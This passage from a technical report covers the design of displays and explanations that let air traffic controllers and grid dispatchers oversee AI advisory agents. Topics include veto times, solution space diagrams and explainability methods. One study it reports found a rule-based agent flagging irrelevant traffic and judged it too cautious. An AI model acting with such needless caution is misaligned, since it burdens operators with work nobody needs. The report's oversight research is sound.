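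To choose a mode, the assistant rates traffic, task load and the controller's mental state as low (1), medium (2) or high (3). It does this for the present and for the near future, and combines the two ratings X:

score = w_now × X_now + w_future × X_future

The weights add up to 1. With equal weights, medium traffic now and high traffic soon give a score of 2.5. The highest of the three scores determines the mode. The thresholds for stepping up and stepping down are different, and a score has to stay past a threshold for a minimum time, so that the assistant doesn't keep switching modes.

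The mental-state rating comes from physiological and behavioural signals, and a high value means that the controller needs support. The assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong without a reliable rating. Because the highest score decides the mode, the formula would let a controller's tiredness alone trigger Proactive-Strong in quiet traffic. Veyrié and colleagues say elsewhere that mental state should support a move to this mode only when traffic or task load is also a concern. A team that copies the design would have to correct the formula.

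Three ratings at two points in time allow 3⁶, or 729, combinations, which is too many for anyone to learn. Veyrié and colleagues therefore trained a small decision tree that reduces them to a few if-then rules, such as increasing automation when traffic is high or about to be. The rule that produces a change in automation can then serve as its explanation. To check and adjust the rules, they collected 215 judgements from project partners, students and expert controllers about when automation should increase or decrease.

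### Showing who owns a task

The CODA display has one column for the controller's tasks and one for the assistant's. Each flight has a card that moves to the other column when a task is handed over. The card sits between the columns while a handover is proposed. A timeline shows upcoming tasks, with lines marking when a decision is due. Coloured areas on a small triangle show whether traffic, task load or the controller's state prompted a change of mode.

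The explanations cover five points: what changed, which flight or task it affects, why now, what happens next and what the controller can do about it. A short message appears automatically, for example warning that traffic and task load will soon be high, and the controller can request more detail. The display doesn't explain the whole prediction model, because the controller only has to judge a single task transfer.

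### What the controllers would accept

The design came out of three workshops in Toulouse in 2023 and 2024. Eight expert controllers took part in total, all instructors with more than 15 years of experience, along with three student controllers and two engineering students.

A major complaint was that the prototype gave controllers only five seconds to veto an action in Proactive-Strong, which they called "much too short". They said ten would be better and 15 better still. A single radio exchange can easily take five seconds, so the veto could expire before the controller has looked at the screen, leaving no chance to intervene. Controllers also wanted to be able to take a task back at any point until the assistant had started on it.

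Controllers plan several minutes ahead, so they asked for the timeline to show mode changes five or six minutes in advance, and found three minutes uncomfortable. They also wanted a symbol on the radar display beside any value the assistant had changed. They preferred the single word "FATIGUE" to a running commentary on their mental state, with details available if they asked.

They didn't ask for more explanation in general. One remark was "You don't want to lose time by checking", and time spent checking is a fair test of whether delegation saves any work. *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), a review and workshop study of AI in aviation, likewise cites two experiments in which more transparency did not necessarily improve results.

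The most specific requests, including the longer veto, came from the last workshop, which only two controllers attended. These requests are good reasons to change a prototype but not enough to set a standard, and 15 seconds may also be too short. Veyrié and colleagues did not measure workload, situation awareness or reliance, and they excluded conflict resolution from the study.

### A job worth doing

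Designers often automate whatever they can and leave the operator to monitor the result, a job that Mussi and colleagues argue people do badly. Passive supervisors soon become less vigilant and more tired, and they lose skills they no longer use. According to Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues, such an operator is slow to notice that the automation needs help, and then needs more time to work out what state it is in before taking over. Both delays shorten the time left before the operator must decide.

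Mussi and colleagues therefore argue that function allocation, the division of tasks between people and machines, shouldn't depend only on who performs each task better. The operator's tasks should form a coherent role with a clear purpose and a visible connection to what the agents are doing. They propose that the operator act as a "director" who instructs one or more agents. A dispatcher might, for instance, set the margin to keep on a corridor and rule out switching at a substation where a crew is working, then let the agents find a remedy within those limits.

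The director role would keep the dispatcher thinking about the grid, and so better prepared to judge an advisory. But a director who never works out a remedy by hand may still forget how. CODA's controllers raised this worry and recommended moderate use to keep their skills. Mussi and colleagues base their case on research into passive supervision and don't report a test of the director role.

It is also unclear how much automation a person can oversee. If an agent takes 40 actions an hour and the operator needs a minute to judge each one, oversight would take 40 minutes of every hour. At 80 actions an hour, the operator could not judge them all, however good the explanations were. Operators could still set limits in advance and review results afterwards, but they would no longer be approving individual actions. A team that promises operators a veto over each action should do this calculation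 for the busiest hour of the day.

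## Building a display that shows the limits of safe action

An operator with a minute to judge an action doesn't have time to calculate angles or power flows. Ecological interface design shows the limits and relations in the abstraction hierarchy directly on the display, so that the operator can see whether an action is safe. Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) explained the reasoning behind this method in *Ecological Interface Design: Theoretical Foundations*, with a focus on nuclear power stations and similar plants, where nobody can observe the process directly. The word "ecological" comes from a branch of psychology that studies people together with their surroundings, which in this case are the work domain.

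### Seeing, recognising and reasoning

The method rests on Rasmussen's division of human behaviour into three levels:

- Skill-based behaviour is practised movement that needs no conscious attention, such as steering a car round a bend.
- Rule-based behaviour means recognising a familiar cue and taking the action that goes with it. A dispatcher who sees a certain line turn red and orders the usual redispatch is working at this level.
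- Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, because no familiar rule fits.

The first two are fast and take little effort but depend on experience. Reasoning can deal with new situations, but it is slow and prone to large errors. Vicente and Rasmussen cite an experiment by the psychologist Brunswik, in which people judged size either by eye or by arithmetic. More people got the exact answer by arithmetic, but their answers varied more than ten times as much.

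People also tend to rely on a display even when they shouldn't. In one study that Vicente and Rasmussen review, control engineers treated a plant as if its parts were connected the way the screen drew them. In another, people who used a diagram to estimate the likelihood of different failures largely ignored the causes missing from it, and so did technical experts. In a third, people with an incomplete diagram made worse decisions than people with no diagram. A display that shows only some of the limits on an action may therefore do harm.

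### The three design principles

Vicente and Rasmussen want a display that never makes operators reason more than the task requires but supports their reasoning when they need it. They propose one principle for each level of behaviour.

To support skill-based behaviour, a display should let operators act on it directly, and its small visual elements should combine into larger patterns, as practised movements combine into longer sequences. In an air traffic prototype from Delft, for example, the user drags the tip of an aircraft's speed vector to a new heading and presses Enter. Van Paassen, Borst and colleagues (2018), in *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control*, add that acting directly on the display isn't always appropriate, since a pilot in turbulence is better off with a solid lever than a touchscreen.

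For rule-based behaviour, each cue on the display should correspond consistently to one limit in the work domain. The operators in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station lacked such a cue. They judged the amount of cooling water in the reactor circuit from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser. This rule normally worked but failed once the coolant began to boil, and the operators concluded that a tank holding mostly steam had plenty of water. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that the display should have shown directly that the coolant had reached boiling conditions.

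To support knowledge-based behaviour, the display should present the work domain as an abstraction hierarchy. Operators can then use the display to trace the consequences of an action without keeping the whole network of causes in their heads.

### Why show limits and not one answer

According to Vicente and Rasmussen, the main cause of life-threatening accidents in large industrial systems is events that nobody foresaw or prepared for. But a system that is working properly always obeys certain relations. In a tank, for instance, the water flowing in must equal the water flowing out plus any increase in the amount stored. A leak breaks this relation, so an operator who can see all three quantities can notice the fault even if they have never seen it before. Since designers can't know which relation will break, Vicente and Rasmussen want the display to include every relation that matters to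 the system's goals.

Ordinary tasks also have more than one good solution. One controller may prefer the smallest turn and another a wider margin, and a display of limits supports either choice. It also lets the operator compare an agent's advisory with those limits, which a display of the advisory alone doesn't.

### Constructing the solution space diagram

The best-developed example for air traffic control is the solution space diagram, which shows the headings and speeds that keep an aircraft free of conflict. Suppose a controller wants to direct aircraft A, and aircraft B is flying nearby at the same altitude. Building the diagram takes four steps.

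1. Draw a circle with a radius of 5 nautical miles around B. This is B's protected zone, which A must not enter.
2. Subtract B's velocity from A's. The result, V_rel = V_A − V_B, is A's motion relative to B, as if B were standing still. Now draw the two lines from A that just touch the sides of the circle. They form a cone with a half-angle of arcsin(5/d), where d is the distance between the aircraft in nautical miles. If V_rel points into the cone and neither aircraft changes course or speed, they will lose separation.
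3. Shift the whole cone by B's velocity. Controllers can't instruct a pilot to fly a relative velocity, only a heading and a speed. After the shift, A is in conflict whenever the tip of its ordinary velocity vector lies inside the cone.
4. Draw two circles around A, one for its minimum speed and one for its maximum. A can reach only the velocities in the ring between them. The parts of the ring inside the cone are blocked and the rest are open.

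The designer repeats the first three steps for every other nearby aircraft and overlays the cones in the same ring. Each cone looks like a triangle on the screen.

Van Paassen and colleagues call the shift in step 3 their breakthrough, because it turned relative motion, which few pilots think about, into something a pilot can control. They later found that robotics researchers had worked out similar geometry, and that a naval instrument from 1892 used the same principles to help ships manoeuvre around one another.

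The diagram sits on the radar display, centred on the selected aircraft. An earlier version occupied a separate part of the screen, and users sometimes lost track of which aircraft it belonged to. With practice, a controller can also use the triangles to read the surrounding traffic. Borst and colleagues explain that each triangle opens roughly towards the aircraft that causes it, and that a wide triangle means the aircraft is close. A line from the centre of the diagram to the triangle's tip gives the other aircraft's speed and direction.

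### Two aircraft on crossing tracks

Suppose A is flying east and B is flying north, both at 480 knots and with no wind. They are 40 nautical miles apart and will reach the crossing point at the same moment, in about three and a half minutes. Relative to B, A is coming straight in at 679 knots, so V_rel lies exactly on the centre line of the cone. The cone's half-angle is

arcsin(5/40) ≈ 7.2 degrees

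and the controller has to rotate V_rel by at least that much, in either direction.

As with the earlier head-on pair, a turn by A rotates V_rel by only half the angle of the turn. This happens because the speeds are equal, which puts the tip of the shifted cone on the same 480-knot circle in the diagram as the tip of A's velocity vector. When a point moves along a circle, its direction from another point on the circle changes half as much as its direction from the centre. A therefore has to turn about 14.4 degrees to restore 5 miles, ignoring the time taken to turn.

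| Change to A | Closest distance to B (nautical miles) | Place in the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Middle of the blocked area |
| Slow to 430 knots | 2.2 | Blocked |
| Turn right 10 degrees | 3.5 | Blocked |
| Turn right 14.4 degrees | 5.0 | On the edge |
| Turn right 20 degrees | 6.9 | Open |

To solve the conflict by speed alone, A would have to slow to 373 knots or accelerate to 618. If it can fly only between 430 and 500 knots at this altitude, both solutions lie outside the ring. The controller sees that every speed A can fly on its present heading is blocked, and that A or B has to do something else.

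The open area shrinks while the controller decides. After 30 seconds the aircraft are 34 miles apart, and the smallest sufficient turn has grown to about 17 degrees. The turn also takes time. Van Paassen and colleagues found that their first version for pilots, which assumed instant turns, could show a heading as safe when it would lead to a conflict. In later versions they adjusted the triangles for a turn at the usual bank angle, commonly 25 to 30 degrees, so the edges are correct only if the pilot banks at that angle.

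A flat diagram can show heading and speed, but adding altitude requires a second view or an animation that previews the effect of a change. The diagram also covers only the next few minutes. For planning further ahead, the Delft group designed a display called the Travel Space Representation, which marks where a controller can place an intermediate waypoint so that the aircraft avoids other traffic and still leaves the sector on time. A design team therefore has to choose the time span of the decision before designing the display.

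### Drawing an advisory inside the diagram

An advisory to change heading or speed is a proposed velocity, so the designer can draw it as a line from the centre of the solution space diagram. *Towards a unified taxonomy for algorithmic transparency* (Zou and Borst, 2026) describes three display conditions from MAHALO, a European research project on AI advisories for controllers. The simplest showed only the line, the second added the diagram, and the third also added a text with the closest distance the agent was aiming for and its purpose.

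Suppose the agent proposes that A turn 20 degrees right. The tip of the line lands in the open area, nearly 6 degrees beyond the edge, so the controller can see that the turn keeps A safely clear of B, with some margin. If the agent had proposed 12 degrees, the tip would have landed in the blocked area and the aircraft would have passed 4.2 miles apart. The controller could reject that advisory without knowing anything about the algorithm. If the triangle of a third aircraft covered the 20-degree turn, the controller would see that the advisory solves one conflict but creates another.

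But the diagram doesn't show the controller why the agent chose right over left. Turning A 14.4 degrees either way gives the same 5 miles of separation. If A turns right, it passes behind B and the two are closest after about 3.1 minutes. If A turns left, it passes in front of B and they are closest after 4 minutes. The agent may have chosen the right turn because it is quicker, or because it learned from recordings of controllers who usually turn aircraft behind one another. The diagram also doesn't show how confident the agent is, or whether it evaluated changing B's course.

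### Domain transparency and agent transparency

The triangles would look the same if a different agent had produced the advisory, or if there were no agent at all, so they provide domain transparency. For agent transparency, the display would need to show the agent's goal, its confidence and the alternatives it rejected.

Zou and Borst split agent transparency into operational and engineering transparency. Operational transparency covers the proposed solution, its purpose and its expected outcome. Engineering transparency covers the alternatives the algorithm explored, the costs it assigned to them and the steps of its computation. They treat domain transparency as their common foundation, because the limits of the domain restrict both the solution and the search for it. They expect operators to need engineering details mainly when the automation fails. Zou and Borst point out that the widely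 used earlier Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which has three levels (basic information, rationale and outcomes), doesn't explicitly include the agent's internal process.

How far domain transparency can replace agent transparency depends on the agent. Borst and colleagues suggest that an ecological display could give insight into the reasoning behind automation. This is plausible for an algorithm that searches for the smallest safe turn, because its advisories will be at the edge of the nearest open area and the controller can soon learn to predict them. It is less plausible for a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, which may repeatedly choose safe headings because of a traffic feature unrelated to safety, then fail when that feature is missing.

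This may not matter much for the decision at hand, because the controller can still catch the hundred-and-first advisory if it points into a triangle. Domain transparency helps less when an advisory breaks no displayed limit but is bad for another reason, such as a turn towards a storm that the display doesn't show. It also fails if the agent and the display use the same wrong data.

### What a grid display would show

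A grid team can't simply copy the triangles. In *What does an 'Ecological Interface' look like?* (2018), Flach, who helped develop the approach, explains that ecological interface design is a process for exploring a work domain and has no standard visual form.

For a dispatcher, the display would have to show which remedies keep every line within its rating, both now and after the loss of any single element. In the invented grid from earlier, two main lines rated at 100 megawatts each share a flow of 120, and a third, longer route is idle because its breaker is open. The corridor can safely carry only 100 megawatts in this state, because either main line would have to carry everything if the other failed. Closing the breaker would raise the limit to 133 megawatts, because the surviving main line would then take only three quarters of the flow.

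A designer could draw these limits as two horizontal bars, one ending at 100 megawatts and the other at 133, with a marker at the present flow of 120. The marker is past the end of the first bar but inside the second. An advisory to close the breaker moves the marker from the first bar to the second, while an advisory to redispatch 20 megawatts moves it back along the first bar to within the limit. If the long route could carry only 25 megawatts, both bars would end at 100, and the dispatcher would see that closing the breaker does not raise the limit.

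Two bars aren't enough to show the safe actions on a real network. An aircraft's unsafe headings form a simple shape because a slightly different heading has a slightly different effect. Grid breakers, however, are either open or closed, and moving one more line to another busbar can change flows far away. There is no obvious way to arrange the 1,024 possible configurations of a ten-element substation so that the safe ones lie together. A designer could draw bars only for the few remedies the agent has shortlisted, but then the dispatcher wouldn't see a better remedy the agent had missed.

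### Published grid designs

*Applying a Cognitive Engineering Approach to Interface Design of Energy Management Systems* (Hoff and Hauser, 2008) presents a display with three layers. The top layer is a circle with nine segments for aspects of the grid such as voltages, line flows and the simulated effects of possible faults. For each aspect, the software calculates an index that is 1.0 when everything is as desired. As the index rises, the segment changes shape and turns yellow or red, so a healthy grid appears as a regular green circle. The middle layer gives detail on each aspect, including a bar chart of the spare capacity on every line. The bottom layer consists of the circuit diagrams that dispatchers already use.

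The circle shows how far the grid is from its desired state and in which respect, but not which actions would help. The bar chart comes closer to showing this because spare capacity limits what a dispatcher can do, but it doesn't show how switching would redistribute the flows. Hoff and Hauser call the design an early attempt. They had not carried out an ideal work analysis or compared the display with a traditional one.

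*Keeping the Lights On Across the Continent* (Tran, Hilliard and Jamieson, 2017) presents an ecological design concept for monitoring grids over wide areas, developed from interviews, focus groups and observations of grid operations. The concept scored above the benchmark in a usability evaluation, which is encouraging but doesn't establish that operators would make better decisions with it.

*Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) presents a more recent concept that focuses on actions. It builds on the GridOptions tool at the Dutch-German grid company TenneT. The screen has a timeline of expected congestion over the next 48 hours, with yellow for equipment near its limits and red for congestion. The dispatcher can hold the configuration of one substation fixed, or restrict the search to one region, and ask the AI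 for new options. This lets dispatchers impose limits they know about that are missing from the software. But they still see only the options the AI has computed, not the full range of safe actions.

### Clutter

With ten neighbouring aircraft, a solution space diagram can contain ten overlapping triangles, and the controller may no longer know which triangle belongs to which aircraft. In Borst and colleagues' design, clicking a triangle therefore highlights its aircraft, and pointing at an aircraft highlights its triangle. The diagram also opens only for the aircraft the controller selects.

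The power engineer Overbye (2022) warns designers against showing something just because they can draw it. He recommends three criteria from a 1994 report by the Electric Power Research Institute: encode information naturally, fit each graphic to a task, and leave out gratuitous graphics. This seems to conflict with Vicente and Rasmussen's demand that a display show every relation that matters to the system's goals. The usual compromise is to layer the display, with details one click away. However, the studies of incomplete diagrams suggest that operators may forget what they can't see. It would make sense for the top layer to show any limit that can make an action unsafe, or at least a warning that the limit is close, and for the lower layers to hold only supporting detail.

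### The need for training

Borst and colleagues' ecological displays always require training and a deep understanding of the domain, because a triangle in velocity space means nothing to someone who hasn't learned how it arises. They therefore reject the expectation some people have that such displays will be self-explanatory.

Vicente and Rasmussen reply that control rooms differ from consumer products because operators use the same interface for the same process for years, which gives them time to become attuned to its patterns. Training still costs money and takes staff away from their shifts, and certification makes it hard to replace familiar instruments. Van Paassen and colleagues therefore recommend adding the new information to existing displays first. For example, a radar screen with an optional diagram lets controllers keep working as before while they learn the diagram.

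In *Beyond Ecological Interface Design* (2014), Borst, Flach and Ellerbroek address such concerns and misconceptions. They expect the label "ecological" to become redundant as designers concentrate on supporting "productive thinking". By that standard, training should teach operators to use the display to understand traffic or power flows, not just to steer around coloured shapes.

### Uncertainty that the display leaves out

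A sharp edge between safe and unsafe suggests more precision than the data allow. In the crossing example, a turn of 14.4 degrees keeps the two aircraft exactly 5 miles apart. If the turn is one degree short, the distance falls to about 4.65 miles, which is a loss of separation.

When the Delft group tested the Travel Space Representation, some controllers chose solutions close to the boundary or in narrow gaps between blocked areas. In response, Klomp, Borst and colleagues (2014) developed a measure of how well a trajectory withstands random disturbances, which they present in *Control space robustness in future trajectory-based air traffic control decision support*. In simulated crossings of two aircraft, the measure provided information that the display lacked. The researchers propose showing it to controllers to help them choose more robust solutions.

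A simpler remedy is to enlarge the protected zone on the display. With a radius of 7 miles, the smallest open turn in the example becomes about 20 degrees. This protects against small errors but blocks 40 degrees of heading instead of the 29 blocked by the true limit, and in dense traffic it could hide the only safe gap. A shaded band between the true limit and the recommended margin would keep both visible but add clutter.

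### Scaling to large networks

A controller's sector contains perhaps a dozen aircraft, while a regional grid has far more parts. Brunhart-Lupo and Gruchalla, of the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, describe a visualisation of synthetic transmission and distribution grids in the San Francisco Bay area with more than 12 million features. Their 100-megapixel display had about eight pixels for each feature. The N-1 rule adds to the problem, because a full check of line losses in a network of 1,000 lines produces nearly a million post-fault flows.

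No dispatcher could read a million numbers, but most of those numbers are far from any limit. A display can keep only the worst post-fault loading for each line, which reduces the million to 1,000, and then show only the lines above, say, 90 per cent. Hoff and Hauser's circle reduces the whole network to nine segments. Each reduction makes the screen easier to read but removes information the dispatcher needs to judge an advisory, such as which fault causes the overload and which breaker would relieve it. The display therefore has to let the dispatcher go from a red segment to the line, the fault and the available remedies within the time left to decide.

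## Generating explanations of an agent's advice

A display of limits can show a dispatcher that closing a breaker is safe, but not why the agent proposed it instead of the redispatch the dispatcher had in mind. An explanation of that choice has to come from the agent. Engineers can build the agent from parts simple enough to understand, or keep a neural network and describe its behaviour with a separate method, which researchers call post-hoc explanation.

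A post-hoc explanation may be unfaithful, meaning that it does not match what determined the agent's output. For example, software could justify every advisory to close a breaker with "relieves the overload", even if the agent chose the breaker because of the time of day. The dispatcher would probably find this convincing, since a good colleague would give the same reason. Specialists can test faithfulness before any operator sees the system. *Explainable Interface for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Kong, Xing and colleagues, 2024) similarly separates model explainability, which is work for algorithm researchers, from the interface, which also needs designers and domain experts.

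Each method suits a different question:

| Operator's question | Method |
|---|---|
| What in the situation led to this advice? | Feature attribution |
| Why this and not my own solution? | Contrastive explanation |
| What would have to change for the advice to change? | Counterfactual explanation |
| What happens if I accept it, or if I don't? | What-if simulation |
| What does the agent usually do in cases like this? | A decision tree distilled from the agent |
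| Which larger goal does this step serve? | Hierarchical agents |
| How sure is the agent? | An uncertainty estimate |

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution scores each of the agent's inputs by its influence on the output. *Position paper on AI for the operation of critical energy and mobility* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024) describes two families of methods. Gradient-based methods calculate how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly. Perturbation-based methods alter or hide inputs and record how the output changes. LIME, for instance, makes many variations of one case and fits a simple model to the agent's responses.

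Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, used gradients to explain an agent that steers one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone. At each step the agent turns 5 degrees left, turns 5 degrees right or flies straight on, whichever has the highest Q (the total reward it expects). The influence of an input sᵢ, such as the heading or the distance to the target, is

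|∂Q_max / ∂sᵢ|

A bar chart of these values is called a saliency map. The position of the no-fly zone scored highest while the aircraft was passing it, and the target scored highest near the end of the flight.

Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift from safety to progress, but the calculation doesn't establish that. It measures what affects the value of the best action, not what makes that action better than the others. Suppose a left turn has a Q of 50 and flying straight has 48, and being a mile closer to the target would add 10 to both. Distance would then get a high score although it has no bearing on the choice. Also, the no-fly zone in this set-up never moves, so the network never trained with it in a different position. The study did not involve controllers.

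### A Shapley calculation

SHAP, another widely used method, is based on Shapley values. These come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings fairly among its members. Suppose that a model predicts the loading of a line in four situations:

| Wind | Another line out of service | Predicted loading |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 70% |
| High | No | 82% |
| Normal | Yes | 76% |
| High | Yes | 100% |

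The dispatcher faces the last situation and wants to know what caused the extra 30 points. High wind adds 12 points if the other line is in service (82 − 70) and 24 if it is out (100 − 76). The Shapley value is the average of the two:

wind = ½ × (12 + 24) = 18 points

The outage adds 6 points in normal wind (76 − 70) and 18 in high wind (100 − 82):

outage = ½ × (6 + 18) = 12 points

The two values add up to the full 30 points. With more inputs, the calculation averages over every order in which they could be added. Thirty inputs have more than a billion possible combinations, so the software estimates the values from a sample of them.

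Restoring the line would reduce the loading by 18 points, from 100% to 82%, although the outage's Shapley value is only 12 points. If the wind dropped instead, the loading would fall by 24 points. These reductions are larger than the Shapley values because 12 of the 30 points arise only when high wind and the outage coincide. Removing either condition removes all 12, but the Shapley calculation assigns half of them to each.

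Even with the right numbers, the dispatcher wouldn't know what to do. The dispatcher can't change the wind, and repairing the line may take hours. The best remedy may be to close a breaker on a third route, which isn't on the list because it didn't cause the problem. The values also depend on the baseline. If the baseline is a windy day, the outage added 18 points. This calculation explains only a predicted loading, so to explain an advisory, the designer has to apply it to the agent's preference for one action over another.

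Attribution is more useful to the people who build and check agents. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025), a paper on industrial compressed air, uses SHAP in three ways. Averages over many cases show which inputs matter most. Plots of each input against its SHAP value let engineers check whether what the agent has learned is physically plausible, and charts of single decisions help with debugging.

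### Checking attributions against known physics

One way to test an attribution method is to apply it to a problem with a known answer. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Explanations of Graph Neural Networks for Dynamic Stability Assessment*, trained neural networks to predict the active power at each node of a standard test grid. The physical equation for this quantity contains the voltages and voltage angles at the node and its direct neighbours. They also added a dummy input of randomly shuffled values, to which a faithful method should assign no importance.

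At the node examined in detail, a gradient-based method ranked voltage angle first and gave the dummy an attribution of zero. Averaged over all nodes, however, reactive power ranked first, although it doesn't appear in the equation for active power. The neural network was using reactive power as a shortcut because it tends to rise and fall with active power. The attribution was therefore faithful to the network, but it would have misled anyone who took it as an account of the physics.

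Sadric and colleagues then took on the harder task of predicting whether a grid stays within its limits after a fault. The network relied mainly on whether a node was a load or an inverter, the equipment that connects sources such as solar panels to the grid. Node type alone explained about 90% of the variation, while continuous measurements such as power flows explained about 2% on their own. This makes physical sense, since inverters and loads behave very differently after a fault. But a dispatcher can't act on this explanation, because they can't turn an inverter into a load.

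The open-source tool *GridExplainer*, by ainetus, draws attributions for grid agents on a map of the network. It scores them for faithfulness, robustness (whether a small change in the input leaves the explanation much the same) and sparseness (whether a few inputs receive most of the attribution). Good scores on all three would not show that the explanation answers a dispatcher's question.

### Why this action and not mine?

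A contrastive explanation compares the agent's action with a particular alternative. In their position paper, Mussi and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller's finding that people usually explain things to one another this way. The most useful alternative is often the one the operator was about to choose.

Take the invented grid from earlier sections, where two main lines rated at 100 megawatts carry 60 each and a longer route rated at 40 is idle. The agent proposes closing the breaker on the long route. The dispatcher was going to redispatch 20 megawatts. All figures in the comparison are invented:

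| | Do nothing | Agent: close the breaker | Dispatcher: redispatch 20 MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each main line now | 60% | 51% | 50% |
| Surviving main line if the other trips | 120% | 90% | 100% |
| Long route if a main line trips | Idle | 75% | Idle |
| Time to take effect | – | 2 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Cost | – | None | €5,000 |

The screen could show a short message instead of the whole table: "After the worst fault, closing the breaker leaves a 10% margin on the main line. Your redispatch leaves none and takes 13 minutes longer." The dispatcher can then reply, for example, that a redispatch of 30 megawatts would leave the same 10% margin.

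Such a comparison can mislead by leaving things out. If a crew is working beside the long route, the table omits the fact that should decide the choice. The software can also make the agent look good by comparing its action with a weak alternative. The 20-megawatt redispatch, for example, is the smallest that satisfies the N-1 rule, so it necessarily has no margin.

More fundamentally, the table describes the grid, and the agent may have had other reasons. Designers can get closer to those reasons by splitting up the reward. Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, train grid agents with a reward that has three parts:

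R = 1.0 × R_survive + 0.5 × R_overload + 0.5 × R_cost

If an agent learned a separate estimate for each part, software could compare two actions part by part. Suppose closing the breaker scores the same as redispatch on survival, 2 points better on overloads and 6 points better on cost. After weighting, its advantage is 0 + 1 + 3 = 4 points, three quarters of which comes from cost. A dispatcher who currently cares more about margin than cost would then have a good reason to disagree. This works only if the agent chooses its actions by the weighted sum of the separate estimates. If engineers instead fit the estimates to an already trained agent, they have to check them for faithfulness, as with any other post-hoc explanation.

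### What would change the advice?

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the situation that would lead to different advice. In the invented grid, for example, closing the breaker would no longer be enough if the long route's rating fell to 25 megawatts.

That limit comes from the physics, so the team still has to check whether it affects the agent's advice. The team can enter the lower rating in the agent's input and run the agent again. If the agent still proposes closing the breaker, the explanation "the long route has enough capacity" is unfaithful because it was not the agent's reason. The agent also has a dangerous fault.

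Software that searches for counterfactuals tends to look for the smallest change that alters the output. On a grid, that change may be impossible, such as a lower flow in one line while all other flows stay the same. There may also be dozens of equally small changes, and the software may show one that the dispatcher can't make. Marzari and colleagues plan to develop counterfactuals for grid agents but call current methods for reinforcement learning limited. According to Mussi and colleagues' position paper, each existing method for planning and control works only with a particular kind of model.

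### Simulating the consequences

What-if simulation lets dispatchers test the agent's advice in a simulator, as they already do with their own remedies, and compare the result with doing nothing or with their own idea. It needs no access to the neural network, and it gives results as line loadings or minutes of delay, which operators use every day.

Because a full simulation can be too slow, Sadric and colleagues used their trained network instead to find lines whose removal would make the weakest point of a grid more stable. In 150 test grids, the best removal raised the predicted stability of that point by about 45% on average. They did not check these predictions by simulation, which would have taken several hours per grid. They propose using the network to pick candidates for simulation. A dispatcher should see whether a number came from the network or from a simulation, because a learned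 predictor may be least reliable in the unusual situations where people most want to ask "what if?".

Simulating only the proposed action can also make good advice look bad, because a reinforcement learning agent chooses an action for its long-term effects, which depend on what the agent does next. Suppose it proposes moving a line to another busbar now and would close a breaker elsewhere in ten minutes. If the simulator applies only the first step, it may show an overload at minute 15 that the second step would have prevented. For a fair comparison, the designer has to simulate the agent's later actions too and tell the dispatcher that the result depends on them.

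An agent that plans ahead can show its planned steps directly. *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Procter, De Ath and colleagues, 2026) reports preliminary findings from sessions in which controllers watched two agents run a simulated sector. One agent, Hawk, follows rules and decides one clearance at a time, while the other, Falcon, optimises the plans of several aircraft together. For a selected aircraft, the display highlighted the "relevant" aircraft, meaning those that limit its safe and efficient options. With Falcon, it also drew the planned routes.

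The highlighting came from the agents' own calculations, so it showed traffic that those calculations had actually used. It let the controllers find a specific fault. Hawk had marked an aircraft as relevant because a faster one was behind it, but the speed difference was only 12 knots, which the controllers called "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious. They valued Falcon's complete plans but found its behaviour harder to interpret than Hawk's, partly because there was so much to take in. Procter and colleagues also found that a controller could understand an agent and still not trust it, if its control of the traffic fell short of professional standards.

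### Distilling a policy into a decision tree

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action, so a person can follow every step. To distil a policy into a tree, engineers record what a trained neural network does in many situations and train the tree to imitate it. They usually expect the tree to perform somewhat worse than the network.

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a decision tree to imitate a neural network on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible switching actions. They trained the neural network by reinforcement learning, then recorded its behaviour only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, so that the tree would concentrate on situations that matter. They sampled three of the neural network's actions in each such state and limited the tree to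 100 leaves, or end points. The finished tree had 199 nodes and was 18 levels deep.

The tree lost no performance. The researchers ran it on 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks each:

| | Completed all three weeks | Average survival (five-minute steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 3 of 100 | 1,584 |
| Neural network (teacher) | 37 of 100 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 59 of 100 | 4,728 |

Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the tree did better than the teacher because the teacher was only partly trained and chose its actions with some randomness, while the tree always takes its top-rated action. The result therefore doesn't show that a small tree can match a strong agent. Fabrizio and colleagues' agents averaged 5,667 steps on a grid of the same size, although the scenarios differed. In one scenario, the tree also briefly pushed a line above 120% of its limit.

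The tree is a faithful explanation if it replaces the neural network in the control room, because its tests then determine the actions. If the network stays in charge and the tree only explains it, the tree would explain an action the network didn't propose in about one case in five, since it chose the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. That figure is hard to judge, because the network used two actions far more than the rest and the study doesn't report how well a rule of always choosing the most common action would do.

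The tree and the teacher can also agree on an action for quite different reasons, because the teacher relies mainly on line loadings and the tree relies mainly on which busbar each element is connected to.

Dmitruka and Freivalds argue that operators may find the tree's tests easier to audit, because operators think about switching in terms of busbars. This is plausible, but they report no test with operators. The tree's first test is whether a certain element is on a certain busbar. From this, a dispatcher can learn when the agent acts but not which overload the action relieves. At the deepest level, the dispatcher would have to follow 18 such tests. The tree seems better suited to an engineer reviewing the agent's behaviour before it goes into service.

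### Splitting the decision among several agents

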